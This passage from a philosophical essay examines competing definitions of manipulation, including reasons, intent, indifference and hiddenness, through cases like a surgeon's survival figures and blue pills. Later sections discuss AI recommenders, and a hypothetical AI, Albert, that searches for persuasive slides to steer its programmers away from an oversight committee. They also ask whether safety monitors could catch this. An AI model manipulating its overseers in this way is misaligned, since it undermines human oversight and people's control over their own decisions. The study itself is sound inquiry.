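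Critics can ask which reasons count. If a patient has an allergy to a drug and no one knows about it, she has a reason to refuse the drug in one sense but not in another. The encyclopedia describes this as a general problem for accounts like Renzo's, because it is hard to say whether someone has interfered with a person's response to reasons without first deciding which reasons the person had.

### Whose standard?

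The other accounts, which say that manipulators offer bad reasons or cause misplaced emotions, also disagree about how to judge which reasons are bad and which emotions are misplaced. Mills and Noggle go by what the sender believes. Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the reasons must actually be bad. Noggle mentions going by what the receiver believes, but rejects it.

Noggle gives two arguments for the sender's standard. The first compares manipulation to lying. People lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. Similarly, Iago would still have been manipulating Othello if Desdemona had happened to be unfaithful. The second, practical argument is that a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who cannot tell when they are breaking it. Senders know what they consider true and relevant, but they may not know what the receiver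 considers relevant, or what is actually relevant. Noggle also doubts that there is an objective fact about how angry or worried a person should be in every situation.

The drawback of this choice is that sincere people never act manipulatively, however misguided they are. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up fear of a minority does not manipulate his audience if he really thinks the fear is justified. The racist can still be criticised for his racism, and may be worse than someone who only pretends to share it. Noggle also says that a sincere advertiser does not manipulate, a case that another philosopher had put forward as a counterexample.

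These verdicts don't fit well with the view that manipulation depends on the receiver's reasoning. Two audiences might hear the same speech, one from a sincere racist and the other from a cynical one, and come away with the same false beliefs and unjustified fear. Their reasoning would be no different. But an objective standard could count honest advisers as manipulators when they happen to be wrong.

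It may help to ask separately whether the sender acted manipulatively and whether the receiver ended up reasoning worse, since the word "manipulation" is used for both. The sender's standard suits the first question, and an objective standard suits the second. Barnhill suggests that we use the word inconsistently on this point, and her own definitions differ. The one in her workshop draft refers to the manipulator's ideals, while the one she published in 2014 refers only to "ideals".

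### The surgeon, the teacher and the seller

The teacher does not manipulate the pupil on any version of this view. The contradiction about the tied stones is a good reason to give up the pupil's belief, the teacher thinks it is a good reason, and the pupil is persuaded by the contradiction itself. The teacher used knowledge of the pupil only to find a good reason that the pupil would understand.

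The surgeon is harder to judge. Mills would probably not object, because a 90% chance of survival is a good reason to have an operation, and the surgeon is not presenting a bad reason as a good one. But the survival figure might still draw the patient's attention away from the risk of dying, so for Noggle the surgeon's aim would matter. If the patient is so frightened that she can think only of death, a surgeon who gives the figure to restore her sense of proportion is counselling her. If the surgeon thinks she is already weighing the risk properly and gives the figure to make her worry less than she should, the surgeon is manipulating her. Renzo could agree that this is manipulation, even if the operation is the best choice for her, because she would be consenting for the wrong reason.

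An objective standard would require a baseline belief or choice to compare with the patient's actual response. Her response to no figure at all wouldn't work, because she would be guessing at the risk. Her response to the death rate is no more neutral than her response to the survival rate. The most promising baseline may be what she would choose after seeing both figures and having time to think, although she would still have to see one of them first. The comparison also depends on whether the surgeon's choice of figure is itself a reason for her to believe or choose differently, for instance because she can infer something about the surgeon's opinion from it.

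The used-car seller resembles the charity collectors in another of Noggle's examples, who raise money for a good cause but don't mention that much of it pays for overheads, including large salaries. Noggle counts this as manipulation because people should attend to all the relevant facts, and the collectors deliberately withhold one. The seller does the same if he believes that the car's faults matter to the buyer's decision. Mills's definition may give the same result, though less directly. Low mileage and new tyres are good reasons to buy a car, but "everything I have heard about this car is good, so it must be good" is a bad argument if the seller chose what the buyer heard.

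The wary buyer will not accept that argument and may ask about the brakes, but the trusting buyer will reason worse because of it. If manipulation depends only on what the message did to each buyer's reasoning, the seller may have manipulated the trusting buyer but not the wary one. He acted manipulatively towards both if what matters is what he was trying to do, though he failed with the wary buyer.

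### Blue pills

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows people associate the colour with tranquillity. The blue pills outsell a rival's orange ones because customers come to believe, falsely, that the blue pills are stronger, although the two drugs are identical. Cohen holds that the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them.

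On this view, the company deceives no one because it has not communicated anything untrue. A pill has to have some colour, and colours are neither true nor false. Cohen contrasts this with an example of Kant's, in which a man packs a suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is leaving on a journey. Most people understand packing a suitcase as a sign that someone is going away, so the man conveys a false message without speaking. A blue pill leads people to believe that it is stronger than the orange one, but it doesn't convey that message.

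Cohen distinguishes deception from manipulation by how each makes judgement go wrong. Deceivers give their victims false information, but the victims' judgement may still work perfectly well. Manipulators interfere with judgement itself, and they can do this with accurate information. Suppose two shops charge 3% more for paying by card. One calls this a surcharge, while the other calls the lower price a cash discount, correctly expecting most people to conclude that it is the cheaper shop. Or suppose a doctor gives a patient so much accurate detail that the patient misunderstands it, as the doctor intended. Cohen classifies both cases as manipulation, not deception.

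Cohen's definition of deception is narrower than the usual one, which covers any intentional causing of a false belief. Cohen requires a false message, stated or implied, that directly causes the false belief. Pavel's truthful remark that he is going to Pinsk would therefore probably not count as deceiving Trofim, because his own distrust misled him. Many people would still say that Pavel deceived him. One can accept that truthful senders sometimes sabotage the receiver's judgement and still think that they sometimes deceive.

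Cohen's distinction also raises the question of whether lying is a form of manipulation. Noggle thinks it is, since liars try to cause false beliefs. Cohen leaned towards the same view in 2018, but *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. Manipulation can certainly occur without deception. When a mother says "After all the hardship I went through in raising you", her daughter may see exactly what she is doing and feel guilty anyway.

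The accounts that focus on reasoning disagree about the pills. Noggle would call the company's choice manipulative, because the company is trying to produce a belief that it knows to be false. On Mills's definition it is not manipulative, because the company does not offer the colour as a reason. If the company instead used blue dye only because it was the cheapest, while knowing how customers would respond, the customers would reason just as badly. But the company would no longer be trying to mislead them, and Noggle, Renzo and Cohen all require an intention of some kind. For them, knowing that a message will make people reason badly is not enough for manipulation, and neither is merely knowing that people will respond. Michael Klenk, by contrast, thinks that a sender can manipulate by being careless about whether the message reveals reasons.

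Cohen also argues that manipulation is much less serious than deception, and is not even wrong pro tanto. People have a duty not to communicate falsehoods, but any duty to make sure that others reason well about the truth is a duty to help, which is weaker and often does not exist. A company that had to disclose the likely effect of its pills' colour would also have to disclose the effects of their size, their name, the design of the box and the wording of the leaflet, which Cohen thinks would be comically tedious. In a 2025 theory, Cohen goes further and treats most manipulation as harmless.

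The point about disclosure is convincing, but the argument from duties is weaker. The shopkeeper with the cash discount chose his wording because it would confuse customers, which is more than failing to help them think clearly. A duty not to confuse people on purpose is a duty to refrain from something, like the duty not to lie, and he could have fulfilled it by using the other shop's sign.

### Withholding evidence for the listener's own good

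Anna's discussion with Bob is in some ways a harder case than the pills, because she wants Bob to believe something true and gives him good reasons for it. Anna is defending a strongly pro-choice position on abortion, and the facts she leaves out concern fetal development. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

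- The sender aims to persuade the receiver of a conclusion.
- The sender believes that the conclusion is true and rationally justified.
- The sender knows of some accurate information that the receiver might take as important evidence against it.
- The sender deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead the receiver.
- The receiver has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

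Each condition keeps some innocent people from counting as manipulators. Anna does not manipulate Bob if she leaves out the facts only to save time for points she considers stronger, and she may put her best arguments first. She also does not manipulate him by leaving out facts she knows he already has. The last condition excludes politicians and salespeople whose audience expects them to present one side. It also excludes lawyers, since a judge tells jurors that the rules keep certain kinds of evidence from them.

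Breakey gives three reasons for thinking that Anna wrongs Bob, the first of which concerns consent. Bob agreed to a discussion, and would naturally want to make up his mind using all the evidence he considers relevant. Anna is more persuasive because she appears to be giving him a full and frank account. If she told him what she was doing, it would no longer work, so she cannot claim that he has agreed to it.

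The second reason concerns Bob's "epistemic autonomy", his standing as someone who can weigh evidence for himself. Anna expects him to reason badly about the facts she leaves out, so she substitutes her judgement for his. This may also harm his thinking in the long run. If he comes across the facts later, his belief may collapse, and he will have good reason to trust Anna less. Leaving them out also denies Bob the chance to learn from a mistake and Anna the chance to discover that she is the one mistaken. Breakey notes that people tend to overestimate their own rationality, so anyone in Anna's position should be cautious.

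The third reason is personal autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own life. Even if Anna were demonstrably a better reasoner than Bob, she would not be entitled to run his life, and his beliefs affect what he does. Running his own life also includes deciding what to learn and from whom.

Breakey rejects the reply that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked further. Bob had no reason to think that anything was missing, and we don't excuse liars just because their victims could have checked. Breakey allows that the value of true beliefs may justify the omission in rare emergencies, but not in ordinary life, where we don't normally override people's consent for the sake of good results. Children are an exception because they have less autonomy to respect, and because good teaching should eventually enable them to judge what their teachers left out.

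These arguments make a good case that Bob has a complaint, but it is less clear that any of the earlier definitions can explain it. Mills's definition does not apply, because Anna offers no reasons that she thinks are bad. Renzo's does not apply either, because she is not trying to make Bob fall short in responding to his reasons. On Noggle's 1996 account, she is counselling Bob, because she is steering his attention towards what she thinks is relevant. Noggle could add that counselling can be wrong for other reasons, for example because it fails to respect someone's right to reject it. If so, Breakey is right that Anna wrongs Bob but mistaken in calling it manipulation.

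Another response is that Anna ignores Bob's own view of what is relevant, a standard that Noggle considered and set aside. One of Noggle's reasons was that senders may not know the receiver's standard. This is a reasonable worry about most senders, but not about one who can reliably predict the receiver. Anna leaves out the facts because she expects Bob to find them important, and the better she can predict him, the less she can claim not to know what he would want to be told.

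The same is true of an honest version of the used-car seller, who believes a small oil leak is nothing to worry about but knows the buyer would worry. By Noggle's standard, he can keep quiet without manipulating the buyer. Breakey would first ask what the buyer has reason to expect. A stranger should know sellers tend not to mention leaks. But if the buyer is the seller's best friend, she may reasonably expect him to tell her anything he knows she would care about. In that case his silence is manipulative, even if he is right about the leak.

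## The view that it depends on what the sender chose the message for

Noggle, Renzo and Cohen think the drug company's reason for choosing blue dye can decide whether it manipulates its customers. This suggests a simpler view, on which only the sender's purpose matters. On this view, it is fine to know how a message will affect someone, and the sender does wrong only by choosing the message to produce that effect.

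This view turns the purpose reading of VAuroch's remarks into an account of manipulation. Anyone who holds it must reject the prediction claim, because a sender such as the clerk with the standard notice can predict a response perfectly without choosing the message to get that response.

One reader of Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* explained the view's appeal in terms of stories. When a cook picks Petrov's breakfast to settle Petrov's decision, the cook seems to become the protagonist. The reader was happy for an AI to act on a model of the world that included them, but not for it to take over their part in their own life story.

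Knowing the sender's purpose can also help the receiver judge how far to rely on a message, even if every word of it is true. A financial adviser who picks messages for their accuracy would have said something different if the facts had been different. An adviser who picks them to get a signature might have said the same thing whatever the facts were, as long as it would still get the signature.

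### Foreseen and intended effects

Ethicists distinguish the effects people intend from those they merely foresee. Suppose two neighbours mow their lawns at seven in the morning, both expecting the noise to wake the student next door. One wants to finish before the heat, and the other wants to wake the student. If the student sleeps through it, the first neighbour has lost nothing, but the second has failed and may try something louder. People who intend an effect, unlike those who only foresee it, tend to adjust what they do until they get it.

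The student is equally tired either way and could reasonably complain about both neighbours. The reader who told Armstrong about the child and the chemical gun made roughly this point in the objection from negligence, arguing that better foresight brings an offence closer to murder.

English law partly supports this. A jury may find that a defendant intended a death if they knew their act was virtually certain to cause it, even if they were aiming at something else. A sender who could predict responses perfectly would be in the same position with every message.

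But not every wrong works like homicide. Suppose a grandmother pays for the wedding of her grandson, a planning officer, knowing that this will make him look more kindly on her application to build a garage. If she paid because she loves him, she has not bribed him, since the payment was a bribe only if she made it to influence his decision. He still ought to pass the application to a colleague, and perhaps she ought to remind him. If manipulation is like bribery, foreseeing a message's effects can make the sender responsible for them without making the message manipulative.

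The same reader also pointed out that someone who pulls the trigger of an empty gun, believing it loaded, can be guilty of attempted murder although nobody was in danger. The reader took this to show that a butler who believed that serving eggs would cause a missile launch would be to blame for serving them. The gun example supports the purpose view at least as well, because attempted murder consists in trying to kill someone.

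The objection does expose a gap in the view, however. Some senders want a particular response and give no thought to how their message will produce it. They may not be trying to mislead or upset anyone, but calling them innocent seems too generous.

### Reckless and careless senders

Marcia Baron tried to fill this gap in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), whose title borrows the legal term for a guilty state of mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarizes her view as holding that manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, but must intend some result and be reckless about how they achieve it. Suppose a charity fundraiser reads out whichever script has raised the most money in trials, without asking why it works, and it works by making forgetful people think they have already promised a donation.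 On Baron's view, he would not be cleared of manipulation by saying, truthfully, that he never set out to confuse them.

Kate Manne argued in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014) that people can also manipulate without consciously intending to. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, partly because the presents make them feel guilty, though she would not recognise this as her motive. If Manne is right, we can't settle what a message was for by asking the sender. A surgeon may sincerely believe that she quotes the survival rate out of habit, but habit doesn't fully explain her choice if she quotes the death rate whenever she privately thinks the patient should refuse.

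Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, offers the most exact version of this idea. According to Klenk, a sender acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sender aims for the receiver to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- The sender disregards whether that method reveals to the receiver any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk's second condition is met if the sender would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the receiver's reasons. The condition concerns the method and not the reasons themselves, so a sender can care about the reasons and still meet it. Parents who bribe a toddler to wear a coat may care very much that the weather is cold, which is a good reason to wear one, but they don't care whether the bribe helps the toddler see that reason. On Klenk's account they act manipulatively, but this does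 not settle whether they act wrongly. He suspects that careless influence is often permissible, especially with young children. He also accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling counts as manipulation.

This improves on the plain purpose view, which implies that the teacher manipulates the pupil, since the teacher chose the story of the tied stones because it would convince. For Klenk, it matters whether the teacher would have told the story even if it had convinced the pupil without showing why the old belief was wrong, and a good teacher would not have. The used-car seller wants the sale, so he would probably still mention the new tyres if tyres were irrelevant to a car's value. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate only out of habit does not meet the first condition, because she isn't aiming at any response.

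On Klenk's gloss, whether a sender manipulates can depend on how well the receiver reasons. Suppose the used-car seller realises that a buyer who is a mechanic will be persuaded only by a full inspection report, so he gives her one. He cares no more about her reasons than about anyone else's, but he would not have chosen the report if it had failed to reveal them, because then it would not have worked. The gloss therefore implies that he has not manipulated her. That seems right about this sale, but he is no more honest than before and would go back to his usual list for the next customer.

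### Senders without human intentions

Philosophers devised these accounts mostly with people in mind. The software that decides what appears in a social media feed also selects messages, but it may not want or intend anything in the way that people do. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommendation system trained to keep people watching. It might do best by steering viewers into a long series of videos, which they keep watching because they have already put so many hours into it rather than because they enjoy it. The system's designers might never have thought of this strategy.

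Baron's account applies most easily to the designers, who intend that people should watch more and may be reckless about how the system achieves this. Manne's could more easily cover the system itself, since it does not require a conscious intention, but Joan has a motive and the system may not. Klenk, by contrast, thought that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them. He argued that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another, so they could hardly aim to reveal reasons. That premise is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI systems can find the faulty step in an argument and explain what is wrong with it. But a system that can reveal reasons may still choose its messages on other grounds, and one trained only to keep people watching would be careless in Klenk's sense.

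Carroll and colleagues separate incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that attributing intent in this sense does not settle whether the system has a mind, and does not excuse its designers. They compare definitions of manipulation on four dimensions, namely incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but do not commit to one definition. If we combine the first three, a system manipulates when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone without their noticing.

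Carroll and colleagues see a problem with leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation. Systems often try actions at random during training, and one of these might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Calling that manipulation seems too broad if the system does not do it consistently. Including intent is also difficult, because there is no agreed way to measure it. They cite a basic definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

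This definition would erase the distinction between foreseen and intended effects in some important cases. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation, and quotes the survival rate out of habit, meets all four of Ashton's conditions. She could have quoted the death rate, she will find out whether the patient consents, she knows that the survival rate makes consent more likely, and consent will earn her money. Yet she may not have quoted the survival rate to get consent or to earn the fee.

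Carroll and colleagues also discuss an idea closer to the story of the leaf blower. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If a system keeps adapting in ways that preserve its influence over someone, that influence seems to be the purpose of its behaviour. An investigator can test for this without settling whether the system has intentions in any deeper sense.

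The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors would drop the requirement that manipulation involve intention. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Cardiff University's summary of their paper *Manipulative Machines*, describes a man called Daniel who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship because of another person's behaviour. This person has influenced Daniel's desires without engaging his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. An account that ignores intentions therefore needs another way to distinguish this person from an algorithm that exploits its users, and Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that one can be found. A natural candidate is the reason for the behaviour. The algorithm may show people certain pictures because of their effect on viewers, since engineers keep the versions that hold people's attention and discard the rest. Nobody selected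 the other person's behaviour for its effect on Daniel.

In a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. People's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can manipulate us because it can make injustices possible. On this account, someone could be a victim of manipulation even if no sender, human or machine, acted manipulatively. That would help to explain why people complain about feeds that nobody designed to exploit them, but the definition depends heavily on what counts as an injustice, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about manipulation.

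### A sender who knows the effect and ignores it

If the fault lies in choosing a message for its effect, a sender could avoid it by giving the effect no weight. Armstrong's butler chooses breakfast this way, and Armstrong would like AI systems in general to do the same. He calls this a form of indifference and says it will be important to define exactly.

To see what the definition would have to do, suppose a surgeon has two accurate leaflets about an operation. Leaflet A gives only the survival rate. Leaflet B gives the survival and death rates, with a drawing of a hundred patients, ten shaded. The surgeon gives each leaflet a quality score *q* out of ten for accuracy, relevance and clarity, and predicts the chance *r* that this patient will consent after reading it. The surgeon then hands over the leaflet with the higher total *q* + *w* × *r*, where *w* is the weight the surgeon gives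 to consent.

| | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (*q*) | 6 | 7 |
| Predicted chance of consent (*r*) | 85% | 70% |
| Total if *w* = 10 | 14.5 | 14 |
| Total if *w* = 0 | 6 | 7 |

A surgeon who gives consent a weight of 10 chooses leaflet A, although she thinks it is the worse leaflet. An indifferent surgeon, who gives consent a weight of 0, chooses leaflet B. Both know the same things about the patient. If the predictions were swapped, so that leaflet B had an 85% chance of producing consent, the first surgeon would switch to B, by 15.5 to 13, and the second would still choose B. One way to find out whether a sender is indifferent is therefore to change only the predicted response and see whether the sender's choice changes.

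The weight can also be too small to change the choice of leaflet. With a weight of 5, leaflet B still scores higher, 10.5 to 10.25, so a surgeon who cares somewhat whether the patient consents gives the same leaflet as an indifferent one. It would be harsh to say that she has manipulated this patient, but she would manipulate the next one if the difference between the predictions were a little larger. A negative weight is no better, because a surgeon who fears seeming pushy and so picks the leaflet more likely to put the patient off has also chosen it for its effect on the decision.

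Setting the weight on consent to zero does not guarantee indifference, because consent can still influence the choice through the quality score. If the hospital measures clarity by asking patients how confident they felt after reading a leaflet, and confident patients are more likely to consent, it will gradually favour leaflets that produce consent. Ties are also a problem, because an indifferent surgeon has to pick between equally good leaflets by tossing a coin or following a convention, which someone has to choose.

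Engineers have tried to build something similar into AI systems. In one method that Carroll and colleagues describe, the system chooses its outputs using a deliberately inaccurate model, in which those outputs have no influence on certain parts of the user's state, such as moods or beliefs. According to that model, the system has nothing to gain from trying to change them. The method need not restrict what the AI knows, since the AI can have accurate knowledge elsewhere and set it aside when choosing. The designers still have to decide which parts of a person the system should leave alone, and Carroll and colleagues see no uncontroversial way to do that.

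Indifference also has a moral drawback. An indifferent surgeon gives the patient leaflet B even if she will die without the operation and leaflet A is much more likely to persuade her to have it. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar objection, arguing that if the right breakfast would stop Petrov from starting a nuclear war, a well-meaning AI should serve it. The commenter added that we hire psychotherapists, fitness instructors and teachers to manipulate us into becoming better, and asked why an AI should not do the same.

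Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clear exception, but replied that he and some other people value a certain amount of non-manipulation. He also gave a practical reason for wanting it, that manipulation combines badly with attempts to have AI systems learn what people value. For a system that can change people's preferences, doing so may be easier than satisfying the ones they already have. Neither reason makes the surgeon's patient any safer. A defender of indifference could let the surgeon say openly that she recommends the operation, and why, as long as she does not choose the leaflet for its power to persuade. Most patients would want to know what she thinks anyway.

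### Can anyone explain something without caring about the response?

Byrnes raises a more basic problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He considers a proposal much like Armstrong's, in which an AI gives people relevant information without trying to make them want anything in particular, and grants that it fits our intuitions well. But he most wants advanced AI to discover important and surprising truths and explain them to people, and he thinks an AI that didn't care what its listeners ended up believing would give useless or incomprehensible explanations. He would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices when people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer way to set them straight.

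Ordinary teaching supports his view. A teacher who did not care how the pupil responded would have no reason to choose the tied stones over the equally accurate algebra. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point against definitions that treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Their example is software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. By design, it has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be more or less useless if it did not pursue that incentive.

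An obvious fix is for the sender to give weight to whether the receiver understands, but not to whether the receiver agrees. The surgeon could then prefer leaflet B because the drawing will help the patient understand the risk, while still ignoring how likely the patient is to consent. This works only if aiming for the receiver to understand is different from aiming for them to reach a particular conclusion.

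Wanting someone to understand is often clearly different from wanting them to agree. A history teacher can explain why eighteenth-century chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, without wanting anyone in the class to believe in it. Pupils can also agree without understanding, perhaps because they like the teacher or want to go to lunch. A teacher who wants them to understand will then keep explaining, while one who wants only agreement will stop. If a pupil understands perfectly but still disagrees, only the first teacher has succeeded. Albert's arguments about exponential growth clearly aim at agreement rather than understanding, because he expects them to work only as long as the programmers misunderstand exponential growth.

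Wanting someone to understand an argument is harder to separate from wanting them to agree with it when the argument is conclusive. Anyone who understands a valid proof sees that its conclusion follows, so a mathematician who wants a colleague to understand the proof knows that he will also agree. But she can foresee his agreement without aiming at it. One test is whether she would want him to notice if a step were wrong, since someone who only wanted agreement would hope that he missed it.

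A more serious difficulty is that senders often take disagreement as proof of misunderstanding. If an adviser is sure that anyone who understood the facts would sign the contract, the adviser will keep explaining until the client signs, and will sincerely describe this as helping the client understand. Albert could easily make the same mistake. He predicts that the programmers will still go to the oversight committee after seeing the neutral slides, and he may conclude that they don't understand the danger. But they may understand it and think they should keep to a contract they signed.

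The choice of subject is also a problem. Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that cares what people believe will in practice affect what they want. It could pick a hundred true things to explain because anyone who understood them would want what the AI wanted, then explain each one clearly, hoping only that people understood it. A rule that the AI must disregard whether people will agree when it writes each explanation would not prevent this. The rule would also have to cover the choice of what to explain, for instance by letting the listener's questions decide. Even that is only a partial solution, because people don't know what they have failed to ask about.

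Some people would say that aiming at a conclusion is not always a fault. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a version of Petrov who thinks of himself as a nihilist and would like as many people as possible to die. A clairvoyant suspects that he is wrong about his own values and sits him down for a respectful conversation, partly to help him live by those values and partly to make sure he does not report the missiles. They agree that the clairvoyant may ask how Petrov feels about imaginary situations but may not shame him with insults. The clairvoyant keeps to these rules and succeeds.

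The commenter still called the permitted methods manipulation, though of a fair kind. On the plain purpose view that is right, because the clairvoyant chose what to say partly for its effect on Petrov's decision. Many people would just call it a good conversation. It seems acceptable because the clairvoyant uses the goal only to choose among methods that are acceptable on other grounds. The same is true of the teacher, and of a surgeon who would never give a patient a misleading leaflet but picks the more encouraging of two good ones. If this is right, "never choose a message for its effect" is too strict, and a better rule would say what the sender may not do for the sake of the effect.

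### Blue shoes

A sender's purpose is hard to observe, so a test that doesn't require knowing it would be useful. The shoe-buying test is an attempt at one, and it checks whether you would have ended up with blue shoes whatever your tastes. The commenter who proposed it added that an AI that wasn't manipulating you would increase your knowledge and let your purchase depend on your tastes.

This works because people and systems that aim at a result tend to compensate for obstacles. A shop assistant determined to sell blue shoes will praise their elegance to one customer and their durability to another. The assistant changes the pitch to get the same result, just as the neighbour who wants to wake the student changes machines. The proposed test resembles the one for the indifferent surgeon, except that it concerns whether the outcome would change rather than whether the message would.

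The shop that truthfully announces that it has only blue shoes is a counterexample, because its customers buy blue shoes or none. The person who suggested it deliberately chose a statement that could be true, and asked how to distinguish manipulation from the effects of the truth. One answer is to imagine changing the facts as well as the customer's tastes. An honest assistant's customers end up with blue shoes because the shop has no others. If it had stocked red shoes, the assistant would have mentioned them, and customers who preferred red would have bought them. A manipulative assistant would have found some way to sell those customers the blue ones.

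Even this test has problems. A shopkeeper who wants to sell blue shoes could send all the red ones back to the warehouse and then truthfully tell everyone that only blue ones are left. The assistant would have offered red shoes if there had been any in the stockroom, so the assistant passes. To detect the shopkeeper's manipulation, we would have to ask why the stockroom has no red shoes. The result also depends on how we describe the outcome. An assistant who sells all customers the colour they like best, but always in the most expensive pair they can afford, passes a test about colour but fails one about price.

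Another commenter objected that people have to judge for themselves what they would have done in other circumstances, and that a good enough manipulator could interfere with that judgement too. Someone who has fallen for the sales pitch may be convinced that they always wanted blue shoes. The commenter who proposed the test replied that it was only the best way they had found so far of thinking about manipulation, and was not meant to withstand an opponent with unlimited power to get round it. That defence is reasonable. The test provides evidence of the sender's aim, and outsiders can often apply it better than the customer can, for example by sending in shoppers with different tastes and comparing what they buy.

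### Halting Albert

The purpose view suggests an obvious way to deal with Albert. One commenter on Reay's *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* thought that Albert's safety systems, if they were working, would suspend him as soon as he began to work out how to manipulate the programmers, which the commenter described as optimising within a prediction of how they would react. Another participant went further and said that such an AI should not even simulate the programmers' reactions. VAuroch replied that an AI would have to run these simulations to find out whether a commitment not to manipulate was worth making.

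Albert first predicts how the programmers will react to the slides he has already made. On the purpose view, he does nothing wrong until he starts looking for slides that will make them agree. A safety system that could distinguish the two would allow the prediction and stop him before he finished the search. A system that stopped him for making any prediction would also prevent him from noticing that a slide was confusing.

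Someone asked the commenter who wanted Albert suspended how Albert's safety systems could distinguish manipulation from ordinary communication. If an AI wants anything from its programmers, even information about their values, it has to choose its words with their reactions in mind, because asking a question is an attempt to get a response. So it seems that Albert would be optimising over predicted reactions whenever he asked what the programmers wanted, and that a strict rule against doing so would stop him from learning anything from them.

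The objection succeeds against the rule as the commenter stated it, but opinion polls suggest how to improve the rule. An honest pollster also predicts reactions, and rejects wordings that people would misread. The pollster wants a question that supporters of a policy will answer one way and opponents another. A campaign that wants a favourable headline looks for a wording that will get as many people as possible to say yes, whether or not they support the policy. Both choose their wording by predicting responses, but only the campaign is aiming for a particular answer.

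Albert can ask his questions like the honest pollster, and even choose the wording with great care, provided he is trying to make the programmers' answers depend on what they think. His second slideshow is more like the campaign's question, since he designed it to get agreement from people who, on the neutral evidence, would have decided to consult the committee.

It may still be hard to build an alarm that distinguishes manipulation from honest informing. One participant doubted that anyone could specify the instruction "don't game me", while another hoped that programmers could look directly at an AI's deliberations for signs that it was thinking about manipulating them. The slides alone might not be enough, because an AI that had searched through thousands of accurate, neutral-looking slideshows for one that would win the programmers over could show them something very similar to what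 an honest AI would have written.

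## The view that it depends on whether the influence is hidden

On the purpose view, Albert's slides are manipulative if he searched for ones that would win his programmers over. Some philosophers would say the slides are manipulative only if the programmers don't know about the search. They hold that manipulation is hidden influence, so a sender who is open about what he is doing isn't manipulating anyone, however reliably he can predict the response.

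The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to the political theorist Alan Ware, who wrote in 1981 that the targets of manipulation do not know or understand how someone is influencing them. Alan Strudler suggested in 2005 that influence counts as manipulation if a chain of events has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the best-known version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. They count an influence as hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

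On this view, nobody escapes outside influence, but people who know about an influence can take it into account. For example, I can discount your praise of sailing only if I know you want me to buy a boat.

In one of their examples, someone agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and his co-authors count this as manipulation, even though she does what she thinks best. If other friends had paraded martinis in front of her, they would have been tempting her openly, not manipulating her, even if she had given in. The articles come close to what VAuroch had in mind, since the friends only supply information and can predict the result. But on this view, they could have avoided manipulating her by sending her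 the articles with a note saying why.

Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of nudging, objects that it is hard to say how much a sender must reveal. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work. A defender of this view can reply that the government doesn't need to, because smokers can easily guess that the health authorities want to put them off, and roughly how a disgusting picture does this. The surgeon's patient is worse placed, because few people would guess that "90% survive" and "10% die" have different effects. The surgeon can therefore hide an influence just by not mentioning it.

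In the story about the articles, the drinker knows what she read and why it put her off. She is unaware only of her friends' plan. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulators hide their motives. Radim Belohrad (2019) says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) says that they use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them. Othello knows that Iago is trying to influence him, but he thinks Iago is advising him as a friend, so he sees no need to resist.

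### Nagging in plain sight

Some manipulators hide nothing. A teenager who nags for a phone and adolescents who press a friend to smoke are open about what they want, and people often recognise a guilt trip while it is happening.

Whitfield answers that manipulators need only be able to plausibly deny their intentions. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this is enough, and a teenager who announces "I'm going to keep on about this until you give in" seems no less manipulative for saying so.

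Susser and his co-authors deny that open pressure is manipulation. If you cannot resist a guilt trip, they argue, the other person has coerced you, and if you can resist but don't, you have acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits well. A daughter may give in because she cannot bear her mother's reproaches, even though her mother has threatened nothing. And if the mother knows that her past hardships are a bad reason for the daughter to cancel a holiday but presents them as a good one, she is manipulating her daughter in Claudia Mills's sense.

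Even Strudler's weaker position, which treats hidden influence as one kind of manipulation but allows for others, seems too strong. A host who wants to go to bed might turn the music down slightly so that the guests start looking for their coats without knowing why. This works only because they don't notice, but few people would hold it against the host. Hiding an influence is therefore neither necessary for manipulation nor always enough, though it is often a good reason for suspicion.

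### Would it still work if you said why?

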